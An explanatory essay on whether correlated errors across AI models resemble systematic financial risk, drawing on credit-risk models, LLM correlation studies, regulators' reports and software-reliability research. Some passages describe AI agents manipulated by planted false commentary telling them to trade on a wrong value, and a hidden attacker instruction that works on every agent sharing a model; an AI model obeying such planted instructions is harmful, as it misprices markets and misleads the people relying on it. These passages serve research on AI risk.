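# Where the comparison between correlated AI errors and systematic financial risk breaks down

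## What systematic risk means in finance and how it is applied to AI errors

Systematic risk is the part of a portfolio's risk that comes from a shared factor and remains however many holdings the portfolio contains. A recession, the standard example, hurts most borrowers at once, so a bank with ten thousand loans loses about the same share of them as a bank with one hundred. Idiosyncratic risk is specific to one holding, such as the risk of a fire at one borrower's factory, and it averages out across many holdings.

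AI researchers have adopted the term "systematic risk". Many organisations now run the same AI model, or similar ones, so they can all be wrong about the same kind of input. If ten lenders use one language model to read payslips, and the model misreads the payslips of people with two jobs, an applicant with two jobs may get the same wrong answer from all ten. In this comparison, the shared model corresponds to the recession. Banks and their regulators have spent decades working out how to measure systematic risk, charge for it and hold money against it, and anyone who accepts the comparison will be tempted to use the same methods on AI. Whether those methods would work depends on how closely the two problems match.

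### Why a shared factor limits diversification

Variance measures how widely a quantity swings around its average, and its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical swing in ordinary units. Take n quantities, which may be losses on loans or errors of AI models. Suppose that each has variance σ² and that every pair has the same correlation ρ, where 0 means that the two are unrelated and 1 that they move in lockstep. The variance of their average is then

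(1−ρ)σ²/n + ρσ²

The first term, the idiosyncratic part, shrinks towards zero as n grows. The second term, the systematic part, does not contain n, so adding holdings does not change it.

A bank with 100 loans, each with a 2% chance of default in a given year, should expect two defaults a year whether or not defaults are correlated. If the loans are independent, the standard deviation is 1.4 defaults, and a year with six or more defaults comes about once in 65 years. If the correlation between defaults is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 4.6. Increasing the number of loans to 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the share that defaults only from 4.6 to 4.4 percentage points, whereas with independent loans it would fall from 1.4 to 0.14. However many loans the bank makes at a correlation of 0.1, the variance of that share stays above what it would be for ten independent loans.

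### The one-factor model

The variance formula takes the correlation as given. It is also silent on how bad the worst years are, which is what a bank most needs to know. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, supplied both with a model in which a company defaults when its assets fall below what it owes. Put on a standard scale, the change in a company's asset value is

X = √ρ·M + √(1−ρ)·Z

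M is a factor common to all the companies, and Z is specific to each one. Both are independent draws from the normal distribution. A company defaults when X falls below a threshold, which is −2.05 for a default probability of 2%. Only M connects the companies, so in a very large portfolio the share of loans that default depends on M alone. With ρ at 0.1, 1.5% of the loans default in a median year. The share rises to about 8% in a year so bad that only one in a hundred is worse, and to about 13% in a one-in-a-thousand year.

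The ρ in this equation is the correlation of asset values, which is easily confused with the correlation of defaults. A company defaults only when its asset value falls far into the tail of the distribution, and two companies with weakly correlated assets will seldom both do so in the same year. At a 2% default probability, an asset correlation of 0.1 yields a default correlation of only about 0.015. The standard deviation for 100 loans is then 2.2 defaults, compared with 4.6 if the default correlation were 0.1, which would require an asset correlation of about 0.39. The same confusion can arise when the model is applied to AI, because researchers usually count errors, which correspond to defaults. Someone who measures an error correlation of 0.1 at a 2% error rate and enters it as ρ will predict a standard deviation about half the true one.

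Even the right standard deviation can mislead, because losses are small in most years and very large in a few. Vasicek describes a large portfolio with a default probability of 1% and an asset correlation of 0.4. Its losses average 1%, with a standard deviation of 2.77%. A lender who wants no more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing needs capital equal to 11 standard deviations, or roughly 30% of the portfolio. If the losses followed a bell curve, 3.1 standard deviations would be enough.

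*An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (Basel Committee, 2005) explains how the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, built this model into its capital rules. The Committee interpreted M as the state of the global economy. It set asset correlations of 12% to 24% for larger companies, 15% for home mortgages and 4% for revolving consumer credit, whose defaults depend more on the borrower's own circumstances. It used a single factor because it wanted the capital charge on a loan to depend only on that loan, not on the rest of the bank's portfolio, and essentially only single-factor models allow this. The Committee did not claim that the economy has a single factor, so its rules are not evidence that AI errors have one.

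### Estimating the correlation and paying for it

Nobody observes M or the total market value of a company's assets, so analysts infer the correlation from share prices, default records or the prices of credit protection. These sources give different estimates. Düllmann, Küll and Kunisch (2008), in *Estimating asset correlations from stock prices or default rates*, note that a series of default rates often holds no more than ten to twenty yearly observations. Share prices are available daily but also move for reasons unrelated to credit. Among the earlier results they list, Roesch's estimates from German default records run from 0.5% to 3.5%, while Lopez's estimates from the share prices of American companies run from 10% to 26%. Because those samples differ, Düllmann and colleagues simulated companies with a known correlation and applied both methods to them, and the estimates from default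 records were too low. They judge this bias to be an important cause of the gap, though not the only one.

A third way to estimate default correlation is from market prices. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a named company defaults, and investors also trade slices, or tranches, of a pool of such contracts. Each tranche covers losses between two set levels, so the price of a tranche that covers losses only after many defaults reflects what investors charge for the risk of companies failing together. Tarashev and Zhu (2008), in *The Pricing of Correlated Default Risk*, found that the correlations implied by single-company swaps were too low to explain tranche prices, and they interpreted the gap as a large premium for correlation risk. Prices therefore reflect both the correlation investors expect and the premium they charge for bearing correlation risk, and separating the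 two requires assumptions. *The pricing of portfolio credit risk* (2006), a working paper of the Bank for International Settlements, found that share and swap prices gave different estimates of how closely companies' assets move together. Data on how markets value rare, very large losses would have resolved the discrepancy, but none were available.

A risk premium is what investors charge for bearing risk, on top of compensation for the loss they expect. On a loan with a 2% chance of default and nothing to recover, a lender needs about two percentage points of extra interest to break even, and anything above that is the premium. *Risk aversion and risk premia in the CDS market* (Amato, 2005) divides the price of a credit default swap in the same way and estimates that the premium was highly volatile between 2002 and 2005. In standard theory, only systematic risk earns a premium, because investors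 can shed idiosyncratic risk at no cost by diversifying. The premium gives a lender a reason to take on less systematic risk, and it pays whoever ends up bearing that risk. The Basel Committee notes that markets will not support interest rates high enough to absorb every unexpected loss, so banks need capital for the rest.

### Systematic and systemic risk

Systemic risk, as distinct from systematic risk, is the risk that a whole system stops working. Writers on AI often need both terms. Credit card losses rise in most recessions while the banking system keeps working, which is systematic risk without a systemic event. A systemic event can also start without a common factor, as when one bank fails through its own fraud and causes the banks that lent to it to fail.

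Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, include the cause in their definition of "systemic risk", which they use for widespread instability that correlated behaviour generates and that impairs the system's normal functioning. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, define systematic and systemic risk separately and then argue that shared AI models bring the two together. (Both work in the Federal Reserve system, but the monograph is preliminary and presents only their own views.) The link between correlated errors and systemic risk has to be argued in each case. The ten lenders who misread the same payslips harm applicants with two jobs, but their shared error need not endanger any lender, let alone the credit system.

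### The mapping onto AI

A deployment is a model that one organisation uses with its own prompts, data and tools. The comparison treats each deployment like a holding in a portfolio, and the other terms follow from this.

| In finance | In the comparison with AI |
|---|---|
| Holding (a loan, a share) | Deployment |
| Loss | Error |
| Market factor | Shared model |
| Diversification | Use of different models |
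| Risk premium | Blank so far |

Ross and colleagues apply the variance formula to AI almost unchanged. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios each, removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and correlated what was left. This leftover behaviour had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging across any number of models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, so adding models could remove at most about half of it. That limit corresponds to an average correlation of nearly 0.5 under the formula.

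Reading this as a measure of systematic risk requires two cautions. First, Ross and colleagues say some of the leftover behaviour may be well reasoned, so not all of it should be counted as error. Second, the seven models were all different, so whatever they had in common did not come from sharing one set of weights (the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves). In an appendix, Ross and colleagues divide the leftover behaviour into a component common to a family of models, a component common to every agent because all of them face the same environment, and private noise. Using models from different families reduces the first component but not the second, so having several models gives little protection if they all read the same false news report. The market factor therefore has at least two counterparts in AI, the table's "shared model" and the shared environment.

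*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a design for automated investment management, illustrates the comparison within a single firm. In it, 21 AI agents build portfolios by different methods and another agent acts as chief investment officer. The paper warns that if all of them run on one language model, apparent diversification across the 21 methods can turn into "a single hidden bet". The correlated errors enter only where language models judge the results, because the agents build the portfolios with fixed mathematical procedures. The paper proposes drawing the agents from several models to "minimize idiosyncratic model errors".

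A flaw in one AI model is systematic when every agent runs that model and idiosyncratic when agents run many different ones, so diversifying the models would make the flaw idiosyncratic. A bank has much less room to change its pool of borrowers, because nearly every borrower it could find lives in the same economy. In this respect, the AI problem may be easier. How much easier depends on how different the available models are, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate that difference, since models from different companies pick identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

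Nagaraj and Lee take the comparison furthest. Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the fraction of the exposure lost in a default, and the size of the exposure. For AI agents, Nagaraj and Lee's monograph multiplies the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", meaning how far the agent's actions can reach. They also adapt the one-factor model, replacing the economy with an attacker's trigger, such as a hidden instruction that works on every agent built on the same model. In their account, diversification fails because agents that share a model go wrong together.

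They also name three breaks in the mapping. One is that a credit model produces an estimate that somebody may review before money moves, whereas an agent acts directly. Another is that attackers study a system's defences to get round them, whereas an economy does not adapt to a lender's defences in this way. This second break is in tension with their conclusion that the one-factor model transfers. The equation may carry over, but past frequencies are a poor guide to its inputs when an opponent keeps changing tactics.

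The third point where the comparison breaks down, according to the monograph, is that AI harm has no counterpart to capital. Financial losses are measured in a common unit and can be repaid later, but leaked records can't be made private again. The argument is strong for leaked records but weaker for an irrevocable payment, another of the monograph's examples, because a firm with enough cash in reserve can absorb that loss even if it never recovers the payment. The monograph's figures are illustrative, and it leaves calibration against real deployments as an open problem.

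### Where the mapping can fail

The comparison depends largely on whether a shared model behaves like a risk factor with a stable correlation. Copies of a model, meaning running instances with identical weights, receive different prompts and data, and most language models pick their words partly at random, so copies can disagree on one task and all fail on the next. Their errors therefore need not have a correlation of 1, even though their weights are identical. The one-factor model assumes a bell-curve factor and a fixed threshold, and AI errors may not fit either assumption. Such models also performed poorly on mortgage securities in 2007–08.

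Financial loss may also be a poor analogy for AI error. A default happens on a particular date and somebody notices it, but an AI system may make decisions that are slightly biased in the same direction for years. This bias shifts the average, and however large it grew, it would not show up in the variance formula, which measures only departures from the average.

The empty row in the table points to another difficulty. A bank that adds to a shared exposure can see a market price for doing so, and another party has agreed to carry part of the loss. The thousandth organisation to adopt a popular model has no comparable price to consult, unless insurers start to provide one.

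Some of the differences make shared AI errors easier to measure and correct than systematic financial risk. Credit analysts observe the default rate once a year, while engineers can run a model on the same question ten thousand times in a morning. Banks cannot end a recession, but a developer that finds a flaw shared by all deployments can sometimes correct the model for everyone at once.

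## The case that correlated AI errors behave like systematic risk

The best argument for the comparison is that it needs few assumptions. The variance formula holds for any pool of quantities with equal variances if ρ is the average correlation across all pairs, whether that correlation comes from shared weights, overlapping training data or a common source of news. It does not require a recession, a normal distribution or a single shared factor.

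In a large pool of models, errors can't be strongly negatively correlated on average, because the average correlation among n quantities can't fall below −1/(n−1), which is about −0.01 for a hundred models. The systematic part of the error therefore disappears only if the average correlation is almost exactly zero, which is unlikely to happen by chance when the models are built by similar methods from overlapping data.

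When models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding a second model removes a quarter of the original variance, and all later additions together remove only another quarter. A hospital that adds a tenth AI reviewer to nine similar ones therefore reduces its risk very little, much like a bank that adds one more mortgage to ten thousand.

### Trading models in a simulated market

Ross and colleagues, who estimated the variance floor of 0.010 for AI traders, give the most direct evidence that this algebra describes language models. They split each trade into two parts. Suppose an asset trades at $100 but is really worth $120. A trader who buys because of the $20 gap pushes the price towards that value, so they call this response corrective. The same trader may also react to a recent price trend, a shortage of cash or an analyst's gloomy note, and they call such reactions non-corrective. To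 separate the parts, they fitted a line relating each model's trades to the gap in one set of scenarios, then used the line to predict its trades in another set. The non-corrective part is the difference between the actual and predicted trades.

The 64 scenarios varied the gap, the price's momentum and volatility, and the analysts' views. Each of the seven models answered every scenario five times, and Ross and colleagues averaged the five answers. For each of the 21 pairs of models, they correlated the two models' non-corrective parts. They then regressed these correlations on the pair's average capability and on whether both models came from the same provider. Capability was a strong predictor whether they measured it with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between rival answers, or with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The regression explained 47.5% of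 the variation between pairs with the Chatbot Arena ratings and 58% with MMLU-Pro. A shared provider had no significant effect in either case.

Ross and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the link with capability but test neither. Capable models trained on overlapping data may learn to pick out the same features, or training them to give answers people prefer may give them the same habits.

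The evidence for the capability effect is thin, though. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model shifts six data points, and a significance test that treats the pairs as independent will overstate the certainty. An appendix lists eight models, not seven, two from each of four companies. Whichever seven were tested, only three pairs share a provider, which is too few to rule out a moderate provider effect. Several models are also small by design, including a Llama with three billion parameters and two of OpenAI's "nano" models, so the results are weaker evidence about the most capable systems than the paper's references to "frontier" models imply.

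A rising correlation doesn't have to mean a rising floor either, because the floor is the correlation multiplied by the variance. A more capable model may answer with less random noise, which would raise its correlation with other models without changing the size of the shared part of its behaviour. Ross and colleagues recognise that capability can push correlation and variance in opposite directions, but the floor they report is for the whole pool, so it can't be used to tell which effect is larger. Averaging five answers also removes noise. Most deployments act on a single answer, and single answers would correlate less, although their shared variance would be no smaller.

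They also checked the formula by drawing random groups of two to eight models from the pool, and the variance of the group averages closely followed the predicted curve. This match adds little evidence, because the formula is an arithmetical identity that holds for any correlated series. The informative result is the size of the correlation.

Even so, not all of that correlation is error. Two competent traders who both sell after a credible warning will look correlated, although neither has made a mistake. The measure also leaves out any bias that stays the same in every scenario.

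Ross and colleagues then put the models into a simulated market. A single asset traded for 100 rounds, and its true value jumped from 100 to 120 a third of the way through and dropped to 90 after two-thirds. Some of the traders ran on one language model, and the rest bought and sold at random. The models saw a noisy signal of the asset's true value, and the price moved with the balance of orders. As the models' share of the traders rose, the average distance between price and true value fell. This happened with all three models, each tested in separate markets: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. In markets without random traders, the average distance ranged from about 1.3 for Gemini, which traded most aggressively on mispricing, to 2.1 for Sonnet, which traded most cautiously. Agreement between the traders helped because the signal they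 agreed on was roughly accurate.

The result reversed when the models all received the same false commentary. In every round, each model received eight comments that said the signal overstated the asset's value by 25–30% and told it to trade on the lower figure. Pricing error rose with the models' share of the market. In markets made up entirely of models, the error was five to seven times that in a market of random traders. When the comments were neutral, every order the models placed moved the price towards the true value. With the false comments, only 68% of Gemini's orders did so, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's, even though Sonnet is the most capable of the three on both measures.

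This reversal fits finance's account of a shared factor well. The exposure that earns a fund its returns in a boom also ruins it in a recession, so a market factor is not bad in itself. Similarly, the simulated traders' common behaviour reduced error when their shared information was good and multiplied it when the information was bad.

The market is highly stylised, with one asset, a true value that trading can't affect, and only five runs per condition, or three in the experiment with commentary. Ross and colleagues varied the proportion of AI traders but left the effect of the total number for later work, so the market experiments don't test the formula's main prediction, that the floor remains however many agents take part. Each market contained only one kind of model, so the simulation can't show whether a mixed population would have done better. The false comments also included an instruction,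 so part of the damage came from models following it.

### Shared mistakes on other tasks

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would produce. The paper examined more than 350 models on three tasks, and two of its datasets came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's Helm, which provided 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would produce 33%. The other leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, provided 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There the figures were 42% and 13%. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and complete agreement scores 1, the two results are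 similar, at 0.40 for Helm and 0.34 for Hugging Face.

More accurate models again gave the same wrong answers more often. On Helm, an average pair of models from different companies gave the same answer to about 60% of the questions that both got wrong. That rose to about 74% when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, while having the same maker added only two percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared maker added seven points and a shared base architecture eight, compared with five for higher accuracy in both models. Kim and colleagues therefore found the provider effect that was missing from the trading experiment, and they had thousands of pairs with which to detect it. Using different makers provides some diversity, but company names are an unreliable guide to how much. Google's text-unicorn and a model from another company, Writer, gave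 the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the two.

The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it can't be used as the correlation in the variance formula. Two models could score highly on this measure while seldom being wrong at the same time. The figure matters most when models vote, because those that share a wrong answer can outvote those with the right one. Random choice is also a weak baseline, since some wrong answers attract almost everyone. Any errors in the answer key would exaggerate the link between accuracy and shared mistakes, because good models would agree on the true answer and both be marked wrong.

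The third dataset is closer to the problem of the ten lenders who misread the same payslips. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, about one applicant in 300 would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random, about one in five got none. That is about the share that would get none if only five or six firms ranked applicants independently and at random. Not all of these rejections were errors, since the simulated firms were all hiring for the same job and some applicants were presumably weak candidates whom any competent recruiter would turn down.

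Correlation also weakens a common safeguard, having a second model check the first. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. Similarly, insurance on a loan is worth little to a bank if the insurer is likely to fail in the same recession as the borrower.

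Forecasting has produced some of the highest correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions have an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Excluding questions whose answers may have leaked into the training data barely changes this. At that correlation, averaging the three models' forecasts removes about 15% of the error variance. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, according to the paper, and averaging the forecasts of three people whose errors correlate at 0.2 would remove 53%.

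However, the human range comes from earlier research, so the humans and the models did not answer the same questions. A surprising event also makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, even if they reason differently, which raises the correlation without any flaw in the models. This second point hardly weakens the comparison with finance, because the market factor also represents shocks that nobody foresaw.

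Some evidence goes against this case. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, compared two kinds of AI in simulations where bank runs could develop. Agents trained by Q-learning, a method of learning from rewards, coordinated closely and were prone to something like a run. Language models were less prone to runs but behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. High correlation in trading or forecasting therefore does not guarantee high correlation in decisions about withdrawing deposits, and anyone who needs a figure for a particular use will have to measure the correlation in that use.

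### What financial regulators have said

Central banks and regulators have described much the same danger, mostly without quantifying it. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considers what could happen if many firms relied on the same open-source model components or data libraries. An undetected error could lead all of them to misjudge certain risks and misprice credit, and the eventual losses could make important lenders cut back on lending at the same time. The Committee likens this to the 2008 crisis, in which collective mispricing of risk helped fuel a debt bubble.

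This is close to a textbook case of systematic risk, because a lender could not protect itself by making more loans with the same flawed model. The Committee also sees ways AI could reduce correlation. Better use of data might make forced asset sales less likely, and investment managers might offer clients more personalized portfolios.

The ESRB (2025) report on AI and systemic risk, written by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, warns that a flaw in a widely used model or a corrupt data update could cause simultaneous failures. Traditional stress tests would capture this poorly because they trace debts between banks, and two banks can share a model without owing each other anything. The advisers add that the problem is old. Risk managers learned the same theory from the same textbooks, and four suppliers already have more than half of the market for financial risk management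 systems. Finance's long use of shared models makes the comparison more natural. It also means that the relevant quantity is how much correlation AI adds, which the studies of language models do not measure.

Regulators have little data on AI-related market correlations. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025, and few of the 28 responses described collecting any. The FSB acknowledges in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that direct indicators are not yet available and that there is still little empirical evidence of AI-driven correlations affecting market outcomes. The report cites a working paper that found links between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices.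 Those links suggest that many traders depend on ChatGPT, but they are not evidence that its errors mislead many traders at once.

As one substitute for a direct measure, the Board suggests counting how many firms use each popular pre-trained model. This count would be easy to make and would show where one flaw could reach many firms. But it would miss similarities between models with different names, so the nearly identical models from Google and Writer would count as two separate exposures.

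A European Central Bank study has since broadened the concern. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (Weistroffer, 2026) examines AI use at banks and asset managers. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study found that one technology could expose institutions to shared risks even when they used it for different tasks. One bank's credit scoring and another's fraud detection might therefore share a risk. But dependence on a provider also includes the risk that its service stops. An outage differs from a correlated error because firms notice an outage at once, whereas they can mistake a wrong answer for a right one.

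How far correlated errors turn into correlated losses depends partly on how often people review a model's output before acting on it. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* reports that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI. It also cites a speech by Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, for a survey in which only 5% of asset managers said they gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. Shared use is thus already common in European finance, but markets in which models trade on their own, like the one Ross and colleagues simulated, are still rare.

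### The analogy as a guide

An analogy can tell people what to look for without matching in every part, so a defender of the comparison can concede most of the differences critics point to between a language model and a loan portfolio. Finance itself uses models that simplify what they describe, such as the Basel Committee's single-factor model.

Ross and colleagues use the comparison in this modest sense. They observe that financial regulators monitor exposures across institutions as well as the soundness of each one, and they call for AI audits that likewise examine how models behave as a population, alongside tests of individual models. They do not propose a price for AI errors or a capital charge against them. They also see a collective action problem, in which each organisation has reason to choose the most capable model available, although everyone might be better off if their choices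 differed more.

The case for such audits needs only two premises. The first is that models' errors are correlated enough to matter, which the evidence from leaderboards, CVs and forecasts supports reasonably well. The second is that testing models one at a time can't reveal the correlation, because a model's score is the same whether or not other models fail on the same questions. Neither premise depends on AI errors following a bell curve or on anyone being willing to insure them.

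This defence works for measuring how much models have in common and for comparing pools of models. It is not enough for a regulator deciding how much money a firm should hold against a one-in-a-thousand year, because that amount depends on the shape of the loss distribution as well as on how correlated the losses are.

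## The case that copies of one model are a single shared fault

Engineers have reason to object to calling a thousand copies of one model a portfolio. A portfolio contains different assets that respond to the same economy, while the copies all share one design. If the model misreads the payslips of people with two jobs, that fault arose once, in training, and every copy has it. On this view, the copies amount to a single holding, so there is no market factor pushing separate holdings in the same direction.

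How people describe the problem affects what they do about it. A bank can't escape the economy, so it sets money aside. An engineer looks for the shared fault and removes it, or installs a second design that doesn't contain it.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure happens when one shared fault makes several components fail together. For example, a power station might install two pumps so that one can take over if the other stops, but both could fail if a technician miscalibrates them in the same way. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists miscalibration among the typical causes, along with vibration, contaminants and improper maintenance. The nuclear industry led the work on such failures, and Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* dates the first guideline on modelling them to a 1975 reactor safety study.

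The beta-factor model has one extra parameter, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from the common cause. The rest are random and affect one component at a time. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* describes this as the most basic of the available models, because it assumes that the common cause always makes every component in the group fail.

Suppose a pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts and β is 10%. If the pumps failed independently, two of them would both fail once in a million attempts. With the shared fault, both fail about 101 times in a million, 100 times because of that fault and once by coincidence. A third pump lowers the figure to 100, and adding more pumps doesn't lower it further.

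That floor resembles the systematic term in the variance formula. When failures are rare, β is almost equal to the correlation between two components' failures, so the engineering and financial models can have the same correlation and still predict very different losses in bad years. For a very large portfolio of loans with a 2% chance of default and a default correlation of 0.1, the one-factor model predicts that about 22% of the loans default in a one-in-a-hundred year. The beta-factor model predicts that fewer than 2% default in such a year, but that about once in 500 years all of them do.

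Copies of a language model seem closer to the second pattern. A recession ruins only some borrowers, but a flaw in the weights is present in every copy. The fit is imperfect because the flaw has no effect until a copy receives an input that triggers it. If only one of the ten lenders has an applicant with two jobs this week, only that lender makes the mistake.

In another respect, copied software is worse than copied hardware. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, note that hardware designers usually assume that their components share no design faults and fail mainly because each one degrades separately. A second identical pump therefore gives real protection. Programs don't wear out, so when an ordinary program gives a wrong answer, a second copy with the same input gives the same wrong answer. (A second copy of a language model may not.)

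### Programs written separately

Engineers who wanted redundancy in software therefore tried using several designs. In N-version programming, different people write programs from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The predicted gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million randomly generated cases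 and compared each version's 241 results per case with those of a heavily tested reference program.

The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 127 expected if they had failed independently. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, when fewer than one was expected, and eight failed together on two cases. The common faults involved versions from both universities, so they can't be explained by the students having studied in the same place.

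Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. More than one student allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees when checking whether three points lie on a straight line.

Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of about 700 per million for a single version and 40 per million for a group of three. If the versions had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about one per million.

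The reply followed several years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, of the University of California, Los Angeles, and some of his former students. The critics called the programming process casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own study of six versions, in which they removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one identical pair.

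Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults is the wrong measure. Four of their versions contained the cosine fault, but it made more than one of them fail on the same case only eight times. Faults that looked unrelated often caused failures on the same input. They found no evidence that the critics had tested for independence. The critics' 64-page specification also dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A later NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 programs and a method closely related to the critics', and according to the reply it also rejected independence. The reply gives one side of the dispute, but one of the critics, John Kelly, took part in the NASA study.

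Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for the one problem they had studied. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability the most critical software needs. Interest in N-version programming has nonetheless revived, because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes people experimenting with many versions of a program written from one specification. If a single language model writes all the versions, they are written less independently than those by Knight and Leveson's students.

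### Inputs that are hard for everyone

A year before the experiment appeared in a journal, Eckhardt and Lee had described how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. In their model, each input x has a difficulty θ(x), the share of all the programmers who might take the job whose program would fail on x. Two programmers chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Across all inputs, the probability that both fail is the average of θ², and

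average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, only the first term on the right would remain. The variance of θ is therefore the amount by which the rate of joint failure exceeds the rate under independence, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each program has a 20% chance of failing on any hard input, and that no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.2% of inputs overall. If two programs failed independently, they would both fail on 4 inputs in a million. Because their failures are confined to the same hard inputs, two separately written programs both fail on 400 in a million. Two copies of one program both fail on 2,000, because whenever one fails, so does the other. The correlation between failures is about 0.2 for the separately written programs and 1 for the copies.

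Eckhardt and Lee gave an example in which difficulty varies more gradually and the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but because difficulty varies, reaching that rate takes 17 programs. They had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so the figure of 17 is only an illustration. They also showed that if more than half of programmers fail on some input, adding programs makes the vote more likely to be wrong on that input.

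This model weakens the objection to portfolio theory because it has the same structure as Vasicek's. His loans default independently once the state of the economy is fixed, just as these programs fail independently once the input is fixed, so the input's difficulty plays the role of the economy. Engineers therefore describe different designs much as financial modelers describe different borrowers, and the two groups disagree mainly about exact copies.

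*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the model to program versions that improve through debugging. Debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. A similar trade-off might partly explain why more accurate language models share more of their wrong answers, although that is a conjecture.

### Software monoculture

The best-known argument about copies comes from computer security. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems and so had the same vulnerabilities. Worms such as Slammer could spread quickly because the next computer was likely to have the same flaw as the last. Geer and colleagues argued that spare machines protect against random faults, but not against an attack that can reach every machine with the same flaw. They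 recommended diversification, citing its use in agriculture and finance.

They proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or a government, and claimed that such a rule "would moot monoculture risk". That is too strong. A worm could still disable half the computers in an industry, and a determined attacker could write one for both systems. (The Nimda worm already had five different vulnerabilities to choose from.)

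Florian Weimer (2003) questioned the emphasis on diversity. In a post to a security mailing list, he said he would rather see companies put adequate resources into managing a uniform system, because most companies that had one were taking no countermeasures. The Slammer worm lends him some support, since the patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for six months when it struck. A single patch can protect everyone who uses a uniform system, but only if they all install it.

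The monoculture argument applies most directly to deliberate attacks on AI. It is weaker for ordinary errors, which don't spread by themselves. For example, one lender's misreading of a payslip doesn't cause the next lender to misread one.

### Lower quality without a shock

When firms share an algorithm, a single failure can affect them all. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without such a failure. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

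Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The figures that follow use the Mallows model, one of those Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. If both firms use recruiters, each hires someone worth 6.21 on average. If one firm switches to the algorithm, its average rises to 6.41 and its rival's falls to 6.14. The rival then does better by switching too, and both end up with 6.19. Both firms now hire slightly worse people on average than they did with the less accurate recruiters, even though each switch helped the firm that made it.

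This can happen because the firm that hires second gets no independent opinion. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, even when the algorithm has overrated that person. A separate recruiter would assess the remaining candidates afresh and might notice a strong one whom the algorithm had ranked last.

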